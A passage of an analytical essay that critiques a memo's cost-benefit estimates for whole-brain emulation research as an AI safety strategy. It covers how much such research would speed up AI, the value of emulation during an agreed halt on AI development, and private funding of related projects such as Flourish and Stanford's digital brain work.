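The memo estimates that spending $100 million on emulation research would bring forward advanced AI by about a day. It multiplies two guesses. Neuroscience contributes about 3% of AI progress, and $100 million is about 7% of a year's spending on the relevant kinds of neuroscience:

0.03 × 0.07 × 365 days ≈ 0.8 days.

The memo's range is 0.2 to 4 days. The 3% is based partly on a list of major advances in machine learning. The idea of a neural network came directly from neuroscience, and a handful of the other advances had some connection with neuroscience. Most of the recent ones, including the design behind current language models, had none.

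This estimate is good evidence that a programme too small to produce an emulation would do little harm, but it doesn't really answer the critics. They argue that neuroscience has contributed little to AI because it is still at an early stage, and that a project close to a working emulation would have made much more valuable discoveries. If the effect grew in proportion to spending, a $30 billion programme would bring AI forward by about eight months, but one that discovered how the cortex learns might bring it forward by much more.

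### Emulation during a halt in AI development

Emulation looks most useful if governments agree to stop developing more powerful AI. A halt could give an emulation project time to finish, and emulated researchers could then work on safety for the rest of the halt. The memo presents this as the strongest case for spending money now and includes a calculation of how much the money would help.

Suppose the halt has the same chance h of collapsing each month, and emulation takes T months to build. The chance that the halt lasts until emulation is ready is e^(−hT). If earlier spending shortens the work by Δ months, the chance of finishing in time rises by approximately

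hΔ × e^(−hT).

The gain is small if the halt is very stable, because emulation will probably be ready in time anyway. It is also small if the halt is very fragile, because even the faster project will probably be too late. The gain is largest when h = 1/T, meaning that the halt lasts on average as long as the project takes. With Δ = 0.3 months and T = 12 months, the largest possible gain is

0.3 / (2.718 × 12) ≈ 0.9%.

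The halt is unlikely to last exactly the most favourable length of time, so the memo uses 0.3%. It also assumes a 1% chance that the world agrees on a halt and emulations are useful, and that having them in time would cut the risk of catastrophe by ten percentage points. Multiplying these three figures gives a reduction in risk of about three in a million for $100 million.

The formula is sound, and its result doesn't depend much on the assumption that the halt has a constant risk of collapse. If the halt instead ends after exactly 12 months, and the project is equally likely to take any time from 6 to 24 months, saving 0.3 months raises the chance of success by 0.3/18, or about 1.7 percentage points, which is still small.

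The inputs are much more doubtful, particularly the 0.3 months. The memo gets this figure by guessing that all the field's work before human-level AI arrives will save between half a month and three months, then attributing part of that saving to the $100 million. It says little of this work would shorten the final project, because scanning mice and building microscopes can go on while AI works out the learning rules. But elsewhere it describes the steps as largely serial, with tests on mice having to succeed before anyone scans a person. If so, a tested scanning method and a stock of microscopes could save considerably more. Saving three months would raise the chance of finishing in time by about 10%.

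The timing of the halt also matters, because the 12-month build assumes that human-level AI already exists and that the halt allows people to use it for this work. If governments stopped AI development before such AI existed, emulation would take decades, and the halt would have to last about as long. If the work took 20 years and earlier spending saved one year, the largest possible gain would be about 1.8%.

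The 1% is little more than a guess. Someone who put it at 10%, and expected the money to save three months, would get a result about a hundred times as large as the memo's. So the calculation doesn't rule out a worthwhile investment, but the investment would have to save a substantial part of the building time, because when the fraction saved is small, the gain can't be much more than 37% of that fraction.

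A halt would also have to cover neuromorphic AI. Otherwise an emulation project could produce the very discoveries that tempted somebody to break it.

### Who pays for the research

The memo estimates spending on emulation itself at the low tens of millions of dollars a year. Related research receives much more, for reasons that have little to do with safe superintelligence.

In June 2026, the startup Flourish was reported to have raised $500 million to build AI from what it learns about real neurons (Deutscher, *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos*, 2026). Tech Times' *Jeff Bezos Bets On Flourish, A $500 Million Startup* (2026) values the company at $2.5 billion and lists Google's parent company among the investors, through its venture fund. Flourish hopes to make this neuromorphic AI run on about as much power as a laptop. The company has raised more than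 ten times as much as emulation research probably receives in a year. This gives the critics' worry some weight, because a well-funded company would be ready to use the results of any laboratory that made progress towards emulation.

Private donors are also paying for a model of the human brain at Stanford. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports that the venture capitalist Mark Stevens, his wife Mary Stevens and the philanthropist Clara Wu Tsai are supporting the project, and that Stanford won't disclose the amount. Researchers plan to record a total of about 14,000 hours of brain activity from roughly 100 people over five years and train an AI model on the recordings. Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) says the project aims to speed up brain research and develop treatments suited to individual patients.

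The Stanford team's "digital twin" won't be an emulation, because the scanners measure blood flow and magnetic fields from outside the head and can't show individual neurons or synapses. The model may learn to predict how a brain responds to a film or a conversation, which would make it a simulation in the strict sense.

Schons's first stage, an accurate model of a fly or a young fish, would test whether researchers can turn a complete map and recordings into a faithful copy of any animal. He estimates it would cost $100 million, a fifth of what investors have put into Flourish.
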